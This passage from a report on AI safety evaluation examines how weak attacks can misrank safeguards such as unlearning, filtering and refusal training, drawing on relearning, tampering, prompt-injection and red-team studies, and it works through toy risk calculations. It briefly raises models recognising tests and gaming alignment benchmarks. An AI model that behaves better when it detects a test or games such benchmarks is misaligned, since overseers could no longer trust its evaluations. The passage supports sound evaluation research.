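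RMU is clearly last in these figures, but the order at the top depends on the number of steps. SGTM was ahead of the strict filter for the first 150 steps, but the two finished level, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have ranked SGTM first instead of finding a tie. The model was also very small, with 254 million parameters, and loss on biology articles is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the model.

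Lee and colleagues compared unlearning methods after 0, 40 and 500 steps of relearning. The simplest methods did well before relearning began but quickly fell behind. Methods designed to resist relearning lasted longer but also deteriorated by 500 steps. The team's own method, UNDO, was the most durable. It unlearns the skill, damages the model's weights with noise and then retrains the damaged model to copy the unlearned one. UNDO had a clear lead on Korean and arithmetic. On WMDP, it lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff between resistance and general ability.

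Recent papers report the results of relearning more often. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), accuracy on the biology questions was 26% after unlearning with NPO and rose to 51% after three passes of relearning. In a separate test with 60 examples, NPO reached 63%, while a version with added protection reached 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by first choosing versions of two methods with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material. After relearning, accuracy is lower with the paper's own addition, a difference the direct score could not have shown.

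The ranking of defences can disappear if the attacker puts in enough effort. Hossain and colleagues tested defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, which is a different aim from removing knowledge. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a defence called Booster cut the score under a deliberately weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another, after the team had tuned it against that attack. Under the full attack, every version of the two defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82. The weak attack therefore distinguishes between the defences only for an attacker who stops early.

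O'Brien and colleagues doubt that many attackers would stop early for lack of computing power, since anyone who can run 100 training steps can easily run a few thousand more. They think a lack of good training data is more likely to hold attackers back. Building the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. If they are right, the number of relevant documents an attacker can get is a better measure of effort than the number of training steps.

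### Models whose weights stay private

A company that keeps its weights private can object that fine-tuning is the wrong reference because its users can only send prompts. ELM's 71% after tampering comes from an attack that those users can't carry out. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their tests went beyond the prompt-only access that RMU's developers had assumed.

The figures from Che and colleagues support the objection on ranking. Measured against the best prompt attack, direct questions misorder 9 of 27 untied pairs (33%), while tampering misorders 16 (59%). For this company, direct questions take the least effort and give the better ranking. The tampering score is still useful as a cautious estimate of the worst result prompt attacks might produce.

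However, five prompt attacks are a small sample of what users will try. Earlier work had reported that one automated prompt search was ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted that search to unlearning and reached 54%, and their three methods ranked in the same order under the adapted attack as under fine-tuning. But to find the prompt they needed the model's weights, which an outsider would not have.

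Fine-tuning becomes a realistic attack on a private model again if its weights leak, or if customers can fine-tune it without seeing the weights, as some companies allow. Even where fine-tuning isn't a realistic attack, O'Brien and colleagues see a use for filtering in private models. A filtered model can still use facts from text it is given, so a company could connect the model to a library of sensitive papers for trusted researchers and withhold the library from everyone else.

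## Decisions a ranking can support and how to check it

A company that has correctly ranked interventions against the attackers it faces can make some decisions from the ranking alone, but other decisions depend on how much risk remains.

| Decision | What the company needs to know | Is a correct ranking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among variants of a safeguard | Which one is safer | Yes |
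| Dropping the worst candidates | Which ones are near the bottom | Yes |
| Tracking progress | Whether the new version beats the old one | Yes |
| Weighing safety against cost | How much risk each option removes | No |
| Meeting a risk limit | How much risk remains | No |
| Releasing a model | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No |

Ranking errors matter least when the decision is which candidates to drop. If a company has ten safeguards and can run strong tests on only six, the errors do harm only if the best safeguard is among the four it drops. Errors matter more when a team tracks progress, because it compares versions over months. The test has to stay the same, scores have to stay well above zero, and the team must not tune new versions to the test.

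### The right choice can still exceed the limit

Suppose a company will release its assistant only if skilled attackers achieve at most 10% of a set of harmful goals.

| Safeguard | Weak score | Strong score |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training | 5% | 26% |
| Unlearning | 9% | 41% |

The weak test ranks all three safeguards correctly, so the filter is the right choice. But all three meet the limit on the weak test and fail to meet it on the strong one. A company that relied on the weak scores would pick its best safeguard and then release a model it should have held back.

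Weak scores also lead to wrong estimates of what it costs to stop each extra attack. Suppose the filter costs $500,000 a year more than refusal training. In the weak test it stops 3 more attacks in every 100, but against skilled attackers it stops 12 more, so each extra attack stopped costs a quarter of the weak-test estimate. If the scores against skilled attackers were instead 40% and 41%, the order would be the same, but each extra attack stopped would cost three times the weak-test estimate.

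A weak test can still show that a safeguard exceeds a limit. If unlearning had scored 15% on it and the judge had been accurate, the company could have rejected unlearning without further testing.

Sakib and colleagues checked their prompt-injection results against limits of this kind. Three of their 13 models stay under a 20% limit when attacks arrive through tool outputs. Two of these three, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, exceed it on the worse of the two routes. The third, Ministral-3B, had looked the riskiest of the three on tool outputs. It stays under the limit at 19.8%, but the margin is smaller than the sampling error. With a 10% limit, two models pass on tool outputs and both fail on the worse route. Sakib and colleagues call these shares illustrative because so few models pass on tool outputs.

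### From an attacker's effort to annual harm

Even an accurate attack success rate isn't enough to estimate how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what else a developer would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, the developer wants to show that an assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The developer is concerned about novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

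The estimate takes four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered.
2. A red team tries to get the answers, and the developer records how long each member takes to get past the safeguards. A separate test measures how much time account bans would add.
3. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful one, how long novices persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.
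4. The developer adds the time spent on evading safeguards to the time novices would need with the unprotected version, and recalculates their chance of success.

The expected harm per year is then:

number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average includes novices who give up early as well as those who persist. The harm the assistant adds is this figure minus the same figure in a world without the assistant.

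Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and every novice gives up after 50 days. Without the assistant, 0.5% succeed. With an unprotected assistant, each request takes half a day, so a novice gets 100 answers and has a 2% chance of success, which we assume is proportional to the number of answers. The company accepts at most $2 million of added harm per year, and it tests two safeguards with a weak red team and a strong one.

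| Safeguard | Red team | Extra time per request | Answers in 50 days | Chance of success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 100 | 2% | $30 million |
| A | Weak | 1 day | 33 | 0.67% | $3.3 million |
| B | Weak | 2 days | 20 | 0.4% | None |
| A | Strong | Half a day | 50 | 1% | $10 million |
| B | Strong | 1 day | 33 | 0.67% | $3.3 million |

If the weak team's figure for B were right, novices would do better without the assistant, so the assistant would add no harm. Both teams rank B as safer, but only the weak team's result puts B under the limit.

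The experts' guesses affect whether an option meets the limit, but not which option is safer. If there are only 2 attempts a year, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth of its value. B is still safer than A, but it now meets the limit even on the strong team's result. A company that only has to choose between A and B therefore doesn't need to know how many people will try to misuse the assistant.

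Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so they choose assumptions that overstate the risk. Their red team is more skilled than the novices, can start with the easiest requests and earns money for getting past the safeguards. They also warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. Overstating the risk is useful for checking whether it stays below a limit, but it can distort a ranking if it inflates one safeguard's risk more than another's. For example, letting the red team pick the easiest requests raises the estimated risk most for a safeguard that is weak on one topic.

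The level of risk also has to stay acceptable after release. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the annual risk crosses the limit three months after someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. A developer that fixes problems within one month would be in time. This would not work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

### Evidence too weak for a level

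AI companies already make claims about levels of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

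The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

A ranking would not fill this hole, because a new model could behave better than its predecessor on every alignment test and still be dangerous in a situation that no test covers. The order itself may also be doubtful. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. If some models have learned this more thoroughly than others, the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use will differ across models.

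METR (2026) ran a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 before its release that showed how the model compared with an earlier one, but not how capable it was. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were not hard enough to give the quick upper bound on the model's abilities that METR had hoped for. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

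For later models, the question was whether they had crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Knowing which model was the most capable would not have settled that disagreement.

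### How often a small experiment picks the winner

Even when a decision needs only a ranking, the ranking has to be correct. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice in a setting without attackers. Training a large language model on every candidate set of texts costs too much, so developers often train small models instead and choose the data that works best for those.

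Magnusson and colleagues checked this method by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of collections for which the small experiment correctly predicts which one does better at the largest size. If there are no ties, it equals 1 minus the inversion rate.

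Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the computation needed for the largest models. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit a curve to scores from several small sizes and predict the score at the largest, but none led to better decisions for the same amount of computation. In principle, only a curve can show that one collection will overtake another as models grow, but these results suggest that a developer who only has to choose between collections doesn't need to fit one.

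Ranking accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, even very small models ranked the collections well, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models did little better than chance. A benchmark predicts well when scores differ a lot between collections, or when they vary little between repeated runs on the same collection.

Small models solve almost none of the problems in two coding benchmarks, so Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This raised decision accuracy on those benchmarks from about chance to about 80%, but it did not help on two maths benchmarks. A safety tester whose attacks nearly all fail could similarly try measuring how close the model comes to giving a harmful answer. The study did not test this, and an attacker might succeed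 in a way that the probability of one particular answer does not reflect.

The 80% figure does not carry over to safety tests in general. Attackers adapt their attacks to a particular safeguard's weaknesses, while nobody rewrites a science quiz to exploit the weaknesses of a particular collection of text. Many of the 25 collections are also filtered or mixed versions of the same sources, so comparing them is more like comparing variants of one filter than comparing a filter with an unlearned model.

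The inversion rates from earlier sections convert to decision accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. When attackers became more capable but kept the same style, the fitted curves implied an accuracy of about 90%. When an injected instruction moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions, accuracy was 55%. Direct questions predicted the order of unlearning methods under tampering 23% of the time. These figures come from different sets of candidates, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the *DataDecide* result carries over best when the real attacker is a stronger version of the one in the test.

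### Checking an order with a few strong tests

A company can measure how far its own weak test distorts the order without running the strong test on everything:

1. Run the strong test on a few safeguards of different kinds, including the one that looks safest.
2. Calculate the gap for each of them.
3. Subtract the smallest gap from the largest to get the spread.
4. Keep the weak test's order for a pair only if the two scores differ by more than the spread.
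5. Repeat the check when a new kind of safeguard appears.

The fourth step applies the gap condition, using the spread as the largest difference between gaps that the company has seen.

Suppose the company has six safeguards and can afford three strong tests.

| Safeguard | Weak score | Strong score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 4% | 26% | 22 |
| Filter 2 | 9% | Not tested | – |
| Refusal training 1 | 12% | 31% | 19 |
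| Refusal training 2 | 15% | Not tested | – |
| Unlearning 1 | 22% | 46% | 24 |
| Unlearning 2 | 31% | Not tested | – |

The spread is 24 − 19, or 5 points. Of the 15 pairs, 12 differ by more than that on the weak test. The other three pairs are the two filters; Filter 2 and the first refusal training; and the two versions of refusal training. The company can now drop both unlearned models. It can't yet tell which filter is better, because they differ by exactly 5 points, so it should run its next strong test on Filter 2.

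This calculation treats the gaps as exact. If each score comes from its own 200 prompts, the 5-point difference between the largest and smallest gaps has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 17. Only four of the 15 pairs differ by more than that. With 2,000 prompts per score, the plausible limit falls to 8.8 points, and nine pairs exceed it. Using the same prompts for both tests and all the safeguards would usually reduce the error further. The company also has to put equal effort into each strong test and check any automated judge's error rates for each safeguard.

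### What three strong tests can miss

Three gaps are weak evidence about a fourth. If the company had picked its three safeguards at random from all those it might compare, the next safeguard's gap would have a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. With *n* tested safeguards, the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), so the company would need to test nine to reduce it to 20%. Choosing safeguards of different kinds probably helps, but there is no formula for how much.

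A small sample can easily miss an outlier, as the 13 models in the prompt-injection study show. Gemini-3-Flash has a gap of 65.8 points between tool outputs and its worse route, GPT-5.4 has a gap of 29.4, and no other model's gap is above 8.7. A random sample of three models would miss both outliers 58% of the time. The company would then see a spread of at most 8.7 points and trust GPT-5.4's lead over Ministral-3B because, at 16.6 points, it is larger than that spread, even though Ministral-3B is safer on the worse route.

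Including the apparent winner, GPT-5.4, in the strong tests prevents that mistake. But if the company picks the other two models at random, it misses Gemini-3-Flash 83% of the time and keeps ranking it ahead of eight models that are safer on the worse route. Strong tests on the three safest-looking models would have revealed both large gaps and the right winner.

A company that mainly wants to choose the best safeguard should therefore run most of its strong tests on candidates near the top of the weak ranking. Those are the ones it is likely to choose, so the most harmful mistake is to miss one that looks safe on the weak test but would do much worse on a strong one. The company can use its remaining strong tests on other kinds of safeguard further down, in case the weak test was unusually harsh on one of them.

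A check also goes out of date. Suppose a supplier offers the company a third filter, built from published jailbreaks, that scores 1% on the weak test. The earlier spread of 5 points gives no reason to trust its lead, because none of the three tested safeguards was built that way. If the new filter scores 60% on a strong test, its gap is 59 points and it drops to last place among the safeguards with strong scores. The company can keep the orders it had already accepted among the other six, unless one of those was also built from published jailbreaks. But if attackers invent a new style of attack, the strong test changes and the company has to measure every gap again.
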